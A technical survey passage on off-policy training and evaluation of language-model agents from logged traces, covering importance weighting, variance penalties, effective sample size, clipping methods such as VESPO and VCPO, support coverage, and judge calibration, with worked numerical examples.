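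Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) ran an early test on language in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. They studied machine translation systems that always output their most probable translation. The logs of such systems contain no random choices to weight by, and a model can improve its score by raising the probability of every logged translation, good or bad. To counter this, they used self-normalization and a model that predicts the feedback. In simulations, their method gained up to 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. For search rankings, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) instead builds weights from users' clicks, which vary even when the ranking does not.

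### What the penalty does to a deployed model

The logging policy gives every trace a weight of 1, so the log provides a precise estimate of its performance. Policies that behave very differently put large weights on a few traces, and CRM penalizes them more. This keeps the new model near the old one unless the log contains strong evidence for a change.

This caution also favors habits that are already common. Suppose a habit appears in 980 of 1,000 traces and succeeds 55% of the time, while an alternative appears in the other 20 and succeeds 70% of the time. Switching completely to the alternative has an estimated risk of −0.70, but the standard error would be 0.19 because each of its traces would have a weight of 50. With λ = 1, CRM raises the alternative's share from 2% to only about 13%, leaving the less successful habit with the other 87%.

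Deploying that model can end the delay. If the developer collects 1,000 new traces from it, the alternative will appear in about 130 of them, and at the same success rates CRM would then switch to it completely. A developer who keeps training on the original log doesn't get this second step. The example also assumes that the log records true success. If the losses come from a filter that accepts bad traces, CRM will count those traces as successes.

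Experiments with search engines support caution when data is scarce. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) simulates clicks on three public datasets to compare two ways of measuring how far a new policy departs from the old one. One uses the probability of each exact ranking, and the other uses exposure, which is how likely users are to look at each document. The table shows ranking quality after 400 logged interactions, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

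| | Yahoo | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| IPS, exact rankings | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.578 |
| CRM, exact rankings | 0.617 | 0.359 | 0.449 |
| IPS, exposure | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| CRM, exposure | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |

Deploying either IPS model would have made the search engine worse. Exposure-based CRM matched the logging policy after 125 to 400 interactions, while exposure-based IPS needed between 1,100 and 11,000. CRM's penalty barely affected performance in the long run because it shrinks as the log grows. After a billion interactions, the two exposure-based methods were within 0.001 of each other.

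CRM on exact rankings did no better than IPS on any of the three datasets and much worse on two. Gupta and colleagues think this happened because they had to estimate the logging probabilities from the log itself, so the penalty pushed the model to copy the rankings it had seen. Agents could have the same problem, because their exact text almost never repeats. Measuring how far a new policy departs from the logging policy by recognizable habits, rather than exact text, would be closer to the exposure-based method, but someone would first have to define those habits.

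In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) calls a new policy safe if it performs at least as well as the one in production. This is a sensible standard for a search engine that already works well, but a model that keeps all its predecessor's flaws also meets it. Gupta also points out that guarantees based on a model of how users click fail when users behave differently.

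For an agent, the case for caution is strongest when an unfamiliar behavior could do serious damage, such as deleting a user's files, and the log has few examples of it. The case is weakest when the developer already knows that the current behavior is bad, or can easily try the alternative on a small share of requests.

### Bayesian and robust versions

*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) later made the pull toward the old policy explicit. It starts from a bound that penalizes the distance between the learned policy and a prior, a starting guess fixed before looking at the data, and uses the logging policy as that prior. The penalty then becomes the squared distance between the new model's parameters and the old model's, which is simpler to compute than a variance over the whole log.

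In their experiments, this beat the usual practice of shrinking parameters toward zero whenever the logging policy was better than random choice, and it was competitive with the variance penalty. It also worked when they had to learn the logging policy from the log.

Faury and colleagues reach CRM from a different direction. Their method considers every reweighting of the log within a set distance of the original and chooses the policy with the best worst case. If chi-square divergence measures the distance and the limit is small enough, the worst case is exactly

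R̂_M(π) + √(ε · Var(u))

where ε is the size of the allowed distance. This is the CRM objective with ε = λ²/n. So the variance penalty guards against a log that is slightly unrepresentative, in any direction.

Using Kullback–Leibler divergence instead makes a trace's influence rise exponentially with its weighted loss. The adaptive version of this method beat POEM on three of the four datasets and was slightly behind on the fourth, Yeast. On LYRL, which Faury and colleagues call RCV1-Topics, wrong labels fell from 0.918 to 0.783 per example. With large logs, the methods performed about the same, as the theory predicts.

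At industrial scale, developers have often used clipped importance weights without a variance penalty. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied importance weights to a YouTube recommender that chose among millions of videos. Several earlier models had produced the log, so the team trained part of the network to estimate the logging probabilities. They also adjusted the weights because the system shows several videos at once. Live experiments on YouTube showed improvements.

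### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

Clipping has a practical drawback for training. Once a trace's weight passes the cap, small changes to the model no longer change the trace's contribution, so it stops influencing the update. Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, replace the cap with a smooth function. With rewards rᵢ of 1 for success and 0 for failure, weights wᵢ, and a negative constant t, the estimated success rate is

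V̂_LSE = (1/t) · log[ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(t · rᵢ · wᵢ) ]

When a weighted reward is very large, its exponential is close to zero, so increasing the reward further hardly changes the estimate. In the two-policy example with t = −0.1, the estimate is 0.56 for policy A and 0.07 for policy B. As t approaches zero, the estimator turns into IPS, and at t = −0.001 policy B is ahead again, 0.67 to 0.60. The choice of t matters as much as the choice of λ does in CRM.

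The two methods are closely related. For t near zero, the log-sum-exponential estimate is approximately the IPS estimate minus |t|/2 times the variance of the weighted rewards. The worst-case formula of Faury and colleagues for Kullback–Leibler divergence contains the same expression. Behnamnia and colleagues add a guarantee for weighted rewards so extreme that their variance is infinite. The guarantee weakens as the values become more extreme, but it does not require a cap on the weights.

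They also trained image classifiers on simulated logs under ten conditions, which varied the quality of the logging policy and added noise to the propensities or the rewards. Their estimator had the highest accuracy in five of the ten, and in three others it was within 0.1 percentage points of the best. It had its clearest advantage when the propensities were very noisy. Even then, weighting could produce a model less accurate than the logging policy. With the better logging policy, which was 88.1% accurate, their method reached 86.1% and every competing method did worse.

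Another line of work reduces the noise instead of penalizing it. Gupta's thesis brings IPS, self-normalized and doubly robust estimates into one framework built on a baseline β:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · (rᵢ − β)

For any fixed β the estimate is unbiased, because the weights average to one, and Gupta derives the β that minimizes the variance. In the two-policy example, the best baselines are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. They leave the estimates unchanged but cut the standard error from 0.029 to 0.022 for A and from 0.26 to 0.14 for B. CRM with λ = 1 still picks A, but narrowly, with a score of −0.58 against −0.56 for B. A policy whose estimate is too uncertain under one estimator may therefore be acceptable under a more precise one.

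Doubly robust estimates can reduce the noise further, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends them to the whole distribution of outcomes. But a variance penalty may miss errors in the prediction model, because an estimate that relies on that model can vary little from log to log and still be wrong.

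## Variance: why weights fail on long agent traces

Counterfactual risk minimization penalizes a policy whose estimate depends mainly on a few heavily weighted traces. On long agent traces, almost any change to the policy leads to such an estimate, because a trace's weight is the product of one ratio for every token the agent wrote.

### Why the weights explode

Let ρₜ be the probability of token t under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy, given everything that came before it. A trace with T generated tokens has the weight

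W = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T

For traces drawn from the logging policy, each ratio averages to one, and so does W. If the ratios are independent and each has variance v, the mean square of each ratio is 1 + v, and these multiply:

E[W²] = (1 + v)^T

Suppose the old model always chose between two equally likely tokens, and the new model gives one of them 55% and the other 45%. Each ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, so v is 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is about 21,000. The median trace has a weight of only 0.007, and about one trace in 20 has a weight above 1. The mean weight is 1 because of a few traces with enormous weights, which an ordinary log may not contain.

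The formula also holds without independence if each ratio has variance v whatever came before it. In real text, most tokens are nearly certain under both models, and a few uncertain ones account for most of the variance.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* (ESS) is the number of equally weighted traces that would give the same precision as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

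The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all n weights are the same and 1 when a single trace has all the weight. It is 500 for policy A, which has a weight of 2 on 500 traces, and 10 for policy B, which has a weight of 100 on ten traces. The ESS is useful because, when the weights are only weakly related to the values being averaged, the variance of the weighted average is about the variance of one value divided by the ESS (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Stable Asynchrony*).

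Because W averages to one, the ESS of a large log is about n / E[W²]. In the example above, the ESS is one trace in 21,000. It would be 37% of the log with 100 tokens per trace, but one trace in 440 million with 2,000 tokens. For the ESS to be half the log at 12,000 tokens per trace, the standard deviation of each ratio could be only 0.8%. Even a high ESS doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, because the log may lack the behaviors that matter.

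Weights that correct for the filter can avoid this problem. In the running example, the weights of 1.11 and 1.67 give the 660 accepted traces an ESS of 643. The ESS stays high because the developer estimated one acceptance rate per habit instead of multiplying thousands of ratios.

### Measurements on language models

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, measured the weights directly. In their setup, a model attempts a problem, a judge writes a critique, and the model tries again. To teach the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt, they train the first-turn policy on second-turn answers.

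The two distributions come from the same model with different prompts. The first-turn policy is given only the problem, while the second-turn policy is also given the first attempt and the critique. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the average log ratio between the two was 0.13 per token and 142 per response, which is a factor of about 10⁶². The paper doesn't state which policy is in the numerator, but since the answers came from the second-turn policy, the positive average suggests that it is the second-turn policy. If so, a typical weight for training the first-turn policy would be around 10⁻⁶².

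A critique in the prompt changes a model's output far more than a single training update does. Huang and colleagues studied smaller shifts in asynchronous training, where some machines generate traces while others update the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with traces up to ten updates old. The effective sample size (ESS) fell first, then the updated model diverged rapidly from the one generating the traces, and reward and accuracy dropped. They saw the same sequence on other tasks and with a smaller model, which makes ESS a useful early warning.

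### Off-policy data that nobody intended

The mismatch between serving and training software can make even fresh traces off-policy. Huang and colleagues report an ESS of only 55% of the batch for their tool-using agent, even with traces from the current model. On their mathematics task, which has much shorter responses, the ESS was about 100%. Some of the gap may be chance, because they estimate the ESS from as little as one training step. But over 5,000 tokens, per-token ratios with a standard deviation of only about 1% are enough to produce it.

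Small numerical differences affect mixture-of-experts models more, because these models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a small difference can change which ones. Huawei Cloud's *AgentOmnia* (2026), a framework for training agents, therefore records these routing choices during generation and reuses them in training. It also turns off a sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Between turns, it passes on the generated tokens themselves, because converting them to text and back can split the text differently. The trainer would then compute probabilities for tokens that the model never sampled.

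The denominator of the ratio needs the same care, and Li describes two valid ways to obtain it. A developer can use the probabilities recorded by the serving software directly, as *AgentOmnia* does, or recompute them in the trainer and add a separate weight for the gap between the recorded and recomputed values. Either way, the correction is a product of ratios, so its variance also grows with the length of the trace. The correction is probably harder for a commercial product, because developers tune its serving software for speed and cost, and one log may mix several versions.

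### Clipping, and the selection it leaves in place

The oldest remedy is to cap the weights, as in CRM. Li gives typical caps of 2 to 10 for whole responses. In the two-token example, a cap of 8 raises the ESS from one trace in 21,000 to about one in 16. But it also removes 72% of the total weight, all from traces that the new model is much more likely to produce than the old model was.

Huang and colleagues compared clipping and masking methods and found that truncating whole-response weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest but did not prevent it. Masking, which discards a trace whose weight is too large, sometimes removed nearly the whole batch. Li recommends discarding traces with extreme weights when they are probably garbage, and truncating the weights when the data is clean and the mismatch is moderate.

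Clipping the weights that correct for a filter restores part of the filter's bias. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of traces with a habit and 5% of those without it. The correct weights are 1.11 and 20, and a cap of 5 reduces the second to 5. A trace without the habit then contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 on average, while a trace with it still contributes 1, four times as much. The table assumes 1,000 traces, 200 of them with the habit, so the filter accepts 180 with it and 40 without it.

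| | No weights | Weights capped at 5 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the habit's odds per round | 18-fold | 4-fold | none |
| Habit's share after one round | 82% | 50% | 20% |
| ESS of the 220 accepted traces | 220 | 131 | 62 |

The cap doubles the effective sample size, but a second round at the same rates would raise the habit's frequency to 80%. Discarding every trace with a weight above 5 would be worse, because it would remove all 40 traces without the habit.

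Song and colleagues dropped the weights altogether, which was more stable and gave better final results than either full or clipped weights. Dropping them also biased the model toward answers written with the help of a critique, but they wanted it to learn those answers. On a filtered deployment log, training without weights instead pulls the model toward whatever the filter accepts.

### Token-level ratios

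Many training methods avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio:

gradient = Σₜ ρₜ · A · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here A is the *advantage*, the trace's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward. GRPO also limits each ratio. A token stops contributing once its ratio has risen too far in an above-average response or fallen too far in a below-average one. *AgentOmnia* sets these limits to 1.28 and 0.8.

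Token-level weights are biased because the text before each token still follows the logging policy. Suppose one early token decides whether the agent falls back on a habit, and the new model chooses the habit half as often as the old one. In a trace that shows the habit, a full-trace weight would halve the influence of every token, whereas token-level weights halve the influence of the deciding token and leave the thousands after it nearly unchanged.

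Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the resulting error in a policy's estimated performance:

error ≤ 2 · A_max · (Σₜ εₜ)²

A_max is the largest possible advantage, and εₜ is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any set of next tokens. In the two-token example each εₜ is 0.05, so over 1,000 tokens the bound is 5,000 times A_max, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound is informative only when the total drift over a trace is small.

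Hu and colleagues therefore keep the token ratios but reject whole traces that have drifted too far. If p is the logged probability of a token and q its new probability, the drift at that token is

d = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

They average d over the trace and drop the trace if the average exceeds a threshold. In one comparison, accuracy leveled off after about 4,000 updates without this check but kept improving with it. When they masked individual tokens instead, training collapsed near update 1,200. They recommend a default threshold of 0.05, although their experiments used 0.001 to 0.01. The two-token example has an average drift of 0.005, so the default would admit those traces even though their ESS under full weights is one in 21,000. The check limits drift per token but does not make whole-trace weights usable.

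### Length normalization and VESPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) keeps one weight per response but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios:

w = W^(1/T)

This stops the weight from growing with length, but it also discards most of the weight's information. If every ratio is 1.01, the true weight is about 2.7 for a 100-token response and 21,000 for a 1,000-token response, but GSPO gives both 1.01. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GSPO for this length-dependent bias. Limits on such a weight are also hard to set. In earlier runs by Hu and colleagues, limits of 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

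VESPO works with the full product W and reshapes it:

w = W^c₁ · exp(c₂ · (1 − W))

Shen and colleagues derive this form by looking for a distribution of traces between the old and new policies. This distribution should stay close to the old policy, which produced the data, while favoring traces that the new policy makes more likely, and it must keep the average weight below a limit. They choose c₁ and c₂ by experiment, using 2 and 3 for traces with a positive advantage and 3 and 2 for those with a negative one. The table compares the results for a 1,000-token trace.

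| True weight W | Truncated at 8 | GSPO, before clipping | VESPO, positive advantage | VESPO, negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.001 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 8 | 1.003 | about 0 | about 0 |

If the new model is twice as likely as the logging policy to produce a good trace, VESPO counts that trace a fifth as much as one whose probability hasn't changed, whereas the unbiased weight would count it twice as much. This down-weighting keeps the model near the logging policy, much as the CRM penalty does, and slows the growth of rare but better behavior.

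On mathematics problems, with each batch of traces split into eight successive updates, VESPO reached an average accuracy of 70.0% on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with 59.1% for GSPO and 57.0% for GRPO. VESPO led by only 1.5 percentage points on a 3-billion-parameter model and tied with another method, SAPO, on an 8-billion-parameter one. Shen and colleagues compare each method's best checkpoint, which hides any later collapse. They also report stable training with 64 updates per batch and similar gains in code generation, but they did not test multi-turn agents.

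### Smaller steps when the effective sample shrinks

Huang and colleagues leave the truncated weights in place and change how far the model moves. Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), multiplies the learning rate by

√(ESS ratio of the batch / ESS ratio with fresh traces)

where the ESS ratio is the ESS divided by the number of traces. If it falls from 1 to 0.25, the step is half as long. They compute the ESS from the untruncated weights, since truncation would hide the problem. VCPO also subtracts a variance-minimizing baseline from the rewards:

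b = Σᵢ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖² · Rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ² · ‖gᵢ‖²

Here Rᵢ is the reward of trace i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that trace's log-probability. The baseline therefore gives the most weight to the traces that would change the model most.

A shorter step adds no bias to the update's direction, although the bias from truncating at 8 remains. But learning is slower whenever the weights are uneven. The table compares VCPO with ordinary training that waits for fresh traces. VCPO used traces up to ten updates old on the first two tasks and two updates old on the third, in which the model could call tools.

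| Task | Fresh traces: accuracy, GPU hours | VCPO: accuracy, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4%, 143 | 41.9%, 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0%, 134 | 71.6%, 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7%, 420 | 27.8%, 169 |

The time savings are clearer than any difference in accuracy, especially on AIME, which has only 30 problems. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy. In a stress test, VCPO stayed stable with traces up to 128 updates old.

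Adjusting the step size cannot add information that the batch lacks. When one trace in a batch of 512 has nearly all the weight, the ESS is close to its minimum of 1, and VCPO still takes about 4% of a normal step, mostly along that trace's gradient.

### Multi-step ratio correction

Between a single token's ratio and the full product there are many intermediate choices. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, multiply each token's ratio by those of the next N − 1 tokens:

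wₜ = ρₜ · ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρₜ₊ₙ₋₁, with n = N

With N = 1, this is the token-level ratio. Larger values of N bring the objective closer to the true performance difference between the two policies, and with N = T it is exact. Yoon and colleagues prove a bound on the bias that is proportional to (T − N)(T − N + 1), so it shrinks as N grows, but their bound on the sampling error grows exponentially with N.

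N = 4 worked best in the experiments. Compared with a similar method that uses N = 1, it raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 27.9% to 30.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 50.1% to 51.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO reached 26.4% and 46.1% for the same models.

Smoothing probably explains these gains better than reduced bias does. For a 1,000-token response, going from N = 1 to N = 4 lowers the bias bound by only 0.6%. Yoon and colleagues also measured smoothing, and found that the weights of neighboring tokens fell on opposite sides of 1 in 10% of pairs instead of 20%. In the version they trained, the extra factors are clipped and cover only later tokens, so if an early token determines whether the agent falls back on a habit, the text after it would still count almost in full.

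### What is different about agents

Agent traces add more ratios to the product and make each ratio less predictable. Huang and colleagues allowed their tool-using model up to five tool calls and about 12,000 tokens per trace. They capped the age of its traces at two updates instead of ten, citing their length and the many tool calls unlike anything in the model's earlier training. Even with this cap, training collapsed when truncation was the only correction.

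Tool outputs cancel out of the weight only if the environment stays the same. If a search engine has updated its index since the agent ran a query, the weight must also be multiplied by the probability of the logged results today divided by their probability then. Developers can rarely compute this ratio. *AgentOmnia* checks in advance that replaying a successful trace always leads to the same state, which is feasible in a simulated environment but not on a user's live system.

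The team also discards traces in which a tool connection failed or the environment did not start properly. This is sensible if the failures are random, but if long or tool-heavy traces fail more often, discarding them is another selection step, and nobody has estimated its propensity.

Deployment logs also contain few traces per task, often just one, because users rarely repeat a request. GRPO needs several responses to the same prompt, and with uneven weights, even a group of eight may have an ESS close to 1. Hu and colleagues avoid groups by subtracting the average reward of the whole batch. With 128 traces per update, using one trace for each of 128 problems gave accuracy within 0.5 points of using four traces for each of 32 problems. The drawback is that any success on an easy task scores above the batch average, so ordinary work on that task can look good.

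Hu and colleagues also had to average over the tokens within each trace before averaging over traces. Without this step, long failures had more influence than short successes, and responses grew until 45% of them hit the length limit.

Developers can avoid the product by weighting traces according to recognizable habits instead of exact text. If the old agent shows a habit in 20% of traces and the new one in 10%, traces with the habit get a weight of 0.5 and traces without it get 1.125. The ESS is then 94% of the log, regardless of trace length. The estimate is unbiased only if the two models do equally well on traces with the habit and equally well on traces without it. If the new model has also become better at honest fixes, the estimate will leave out that improvement.

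## Coverage: behaviors missing from the log, and when fresh traces are needed

Weighting traces by habit avoids the enormous products that make whole-trace weights useless, but it can only reweight traces that are in the log. If the old agent never tried a behavior, or the filter never accepted it, the log has no information about how well that behavior works.

### The support condition

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this problem for systems such as voice assistants and recommenders. A logging policy has *full support* for a target policy if it sometimes produces everything that the target policy might produce. For every request x and behavior y,

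π(y | x) > 0 implies π₀(y | x) > 0

A developer who keeps only accepted traces needs a stronger condition, because the filter must sometimes accept the behavior too:

π(y | x) > 0 implies π₀(y | x) · a(x, y) > 0

Suppose an agent can repair a broken build by patching the code or by upgrading a dependency. The deployed version always patches, and 60% of its patches work. A candidate model would upgrade half the time and patch the other half. If upgrades succeed at an unknown rate s, the candidate's success rate is 30% + s/2, which could be anything from 30% to 80%. Collecting more traces from the deployed version would not narrow this range, because none of them would include an upgrade.

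The estimators still return a number when behaviors are missing from the log. IPS in effect scores unlogged behaviors as zero, so it converges to a success rate of 30% if zero means failure and 80% if zero means success. The self-normalized estimate converges to 60%, which would be right only if upgrades worked exactly as well as patches.

Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the bias of IPS is minus the average reward that the target policy would earn from unlogged behaviors. They call the target policy's total probability of such behaviors the *support divergence*:

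D(π | π₀) = E_x [ Σ π(y | x) over all y with π₀(y | x) = 0 ]

In the example it is 0.5. Training makes the problem worse because it selects the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose rewards run from −1 for failure to 0 for success. IPS then scores unlogged behaviors as 0, the same as successes. Suppose also that a bad policy spends 60% of its probability on unlogged behaviors that always fail, and its true average reward is −0.7. IPS leaves out the −0.6 from those failures and estimates −0.1, the same as for a policy whose true average is −0.1. Training may then return the bad policy even with unlimited data.

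The training set lacks both behaviors that the filter always rejects and behaviors that the agent never tried. The rejected ones can be easier to recover, because a developer who stored those traces can check them. For behaviors that the agent never tried, someone has to run the agent again.

### Missing behaviors and rare ones

A language model that samples without cutoffs gives every possible text some probability, so the support condition holds in theory. In practice, the log must be large enough to contain the behavior.

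Suppose the deployed agent does upgrade, but only once in 10,000 requests, and 90% of upgrades work. The candidate's true success rate is then 75%. A log of a million traces would contain about 100 upgrades, each with a weight of 5,000, so the IPS estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This error comes from ordinary high variance, so more data would reduce it.

A log of 1,000 traces has a 90% chance of containing no upgrades. If it contains none, IPS estimates the candidate at about 30%, with a calculated standard error of 0.8 points. The effective sample size is the full 1,000, since all the traces have the same weight. The estimate is 45 points too low, but neither the standard error nor the effective sample size shows this. Clipping and a variance penalty can't help, because no weight is too large and the calculated variance is small.

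The average weight is a better warning sign. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5, and the shortfall is an estimate of the support divergence. This check works for weights based on a few recognizable behaviors, but not for whole-trace weights, because their average in an ordinary log can fall far below 1 even with full support.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare several ways to learn from a log that is missing some behaviors. Forbidding every unlogged behavior removes the bias, but the system then has to check the old policy before it acts, and after several rounds of training it has to check every earlier policy too. This rule would also prevent each new version of an agent from learning anything its predecessors never did. Another approach is to predict the missing rewards with a model, but the results are only as good as the predictions. Sachdeva and colleagues found it particularly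 effective to consider only policies that rarely choose unlogged behaviors.

When more behaviors are possible, the log covers them more thinly. Aouali notes that reward models then have to extrapolate, with a strong bias. His remedy assumes that actions share hidden features, so data on one action is informative about others. Under that assumption, he proves that learning converges without full support. An agent's developer might similarly use upgrades in other projects to predict how upgrades would work in the current one, but couldn't tell from the log alone whether the projects are similar enough.

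### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested how well logged responses can rank language models. They took 5,000 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and kept the 4,961 with complete data. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. They compared it with four others: a clone that differed only in its random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful configuration.

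A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, which Landesberg and Narayan call the oracle, at about 16 times the cost. In a step called *calibration*, they used reference scores for between 5% and 100% of the responses to fit an increasing curve that maps judge scores to expected reference scores. The best version also accounted for response length, to correct for judges' preference for long answers.

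They ran 13 estimators with five sample sizes, five amounts of reference data and 50 random seeds, or 16,250 runs in total. The table shows how often some of these estimators put a pair of policies in the right order and how often they identified the best of the five. Guessing would order a pair correctly 50% of the time and identify the best policy 20% of the time.

| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Best policy identified |
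|---|---|---|
| Logged responses, self-normalized IPS | 38% | 9% |
| Logged responses, IPS with stabilized weights | 47% | 19% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% | 88% |
| Fresh responses, uncalibrated judge | 91% | 80% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated judge, adjusted for length | 94.4% | 90% |

Landesberg and Narayan had expected stabilized weights to fix IPS. Stabilization replaces each weight with a smoother one that depends only on the judge's score, and keeps the average at 1. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, it raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but the rankings were still no better than chance.

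The stabilized weights were probably too even to be useful. At an effective sample size of 95%, their standard deviation is only 0.23 around an average of 1, so every policy's estimate stays close to the logging policy's score. This would also explain why stabilized IPS had a typical error of only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the method with fresh responses. That comparison left out the unhelpful policy, and the others all scored around 0.75.

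The doubly robust estimator performed about as well as fresh responses alone, though Landesberg and Narayan had also expected it to perform best because it combines logged and fresh responses. Nearly all of its accuracy came from its prediction model, and the weighted correction added noise.

### The precision bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure of IPS with a lower limit on its standard error. They choose a region of responses that are typical of the target policy, and prove that

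standard error ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²)

The first factor is the ordinary sampling error, where n is the number of logged responses. The outcome has a standard deviation for each fixed prompt and response in the region, and σ is the smallest of these.

The second factor is the penalty for poor coverage. The target policy puts a share α of its responses in the region, and the logging policy puts a share β there. If α is 90% and β is 19%, the penalty is 0.9/√0.19, or about 2.1.

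The last factor measures the mismatch between the two policies inside the region. The logging policy may visit the region often but concentrate on different responses there. The quantity χ² is zero if both policies divide their probability within the region in the same proportions, and it grows without limit as the proportions diverge.

Landesberg and Narayan measure coverage using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability under the target policy. They average surprisal over the tokens in each response and set a threshold that 90% of the target policy's own responses fall below. *Target-typicality coverage* (TTC) is the share of logged responses below the same threshold. They advise against relying on logged responses when TTC is under 70%.

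| Target policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS | TTC | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9-fold |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61-fold |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24-fold |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38-fold |

Making up for a 24-fold increase in the standard error would take about 570 times as much data, and a 61-fold increase about 3,700 times as much.

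If the reported increase is the product of the last two factors in the bound, the larger model's 24 is a coverage penalty of 2.1 times a mismatch of about 11, and the new prompt's 61 is 1.3 times about 47. The new prompt has the worst precision of the three changed policies even though it has the best coverage. Most of the loss therefore comes from uneven weights inside the region, which is also the problem with long traces, rather than from poor coverage. A low TTC is still a good reason to distrust an estimate, but an estimate can be unreliable even when TTC is high.

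The bound also includes only the noise that remains once the prompt and response are fixed. If a test suite always returns the same result for the same patch, σ = 0 and the lower limit is zero, even though the estimate can still be very noisy.

Errors in the recorded probabilities also lowered the effective sample size. The clone was the same model with the same prompt, so all its weights should have been 1 and its effective sample size 100%, but the measured figure was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan had obtained the probabilities by sending finished responses back through a hosted service, and they suspect the errors came from differences in tokenization and numerical variation between calls. They can't cleanly separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage.

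In simulations with exact probabilities, sequences ranged from 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large policy changes, TTC fell from above 80% to below 1% as sequences grew longer, and IPS error rose from about 0.02 to 0.5. The error with fresh responses stayed near 0.01. For the smallest policy change, TTC was still above 70% beyond 100 tokens.

Landesberg and Narayan's simulation shows that whole-sequence weights fail, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that no estimator can overcome this limit from logs alone. The outcome in the simulation depends only on the first token. A developer who knew that could weight each sequence by the ratio for the first token only and get a usable estimate at any length.

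Landesberg and Narayan accept off-policy estimates for short outputs, near-identical policies, and choices among a fixed set of tools. In their benchmark, only the clone met the 70% threshold.

### Testing the judge on each new policy

Fresh responses remove the need for weights, but the judge still has to score them correctly. A calibration curve fitted to one model's responses may be wrong for another's, because the new model may write in a style that the judge overrates.

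Landesberg and Narayan test for this with a small random sample of each policy's responses. For each response they compute a residual, the reference score minus the calibrated judge score. If the average residual is zero, the calibrated judge gives the right average for that policy. They recommend 50 to 200 reference scores per policy.

The clone, the new prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average residual of −0.31, so the judge had rated it far too high. It still ranked last, with a corrected score of about 0.48. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

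A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 100 responses will miss a bias of 0.03 about two times in three. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a judge overrates traces with a habit by 0.20 and underrates the others by 0.05. If 20% of the traces show the habit, the average residual is zero and the policy passes. If the next model shows the habit in half its traces, the judge overrates that model by 0.075 on average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking residuals separately at different score levels, which would catch some of these cases. A developer who suspects a habit can also run a separate test on the traces that show it.

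The reference scores in the main benchmark came from GPT-5, so the 94% measures how well a cheap model reproduces an expensive model's rankings. If GPT-5 and the cheap judge share a bias, the residual test will not detect it. Landesberg and Narayan expect production systems to use human ratings or business outcomes instead, and treat the choice of reference as outside their method.

### Generating fresh traces

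For chat responses, fresh generation is usually the easiest solution. With 5,000 prompts and reference scores for 5% of one policy's responses, Landesberg and Narayan ranked 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything with GPT-5. That cost excludes the residual tests, which they expect to add 10% to 20% at first.

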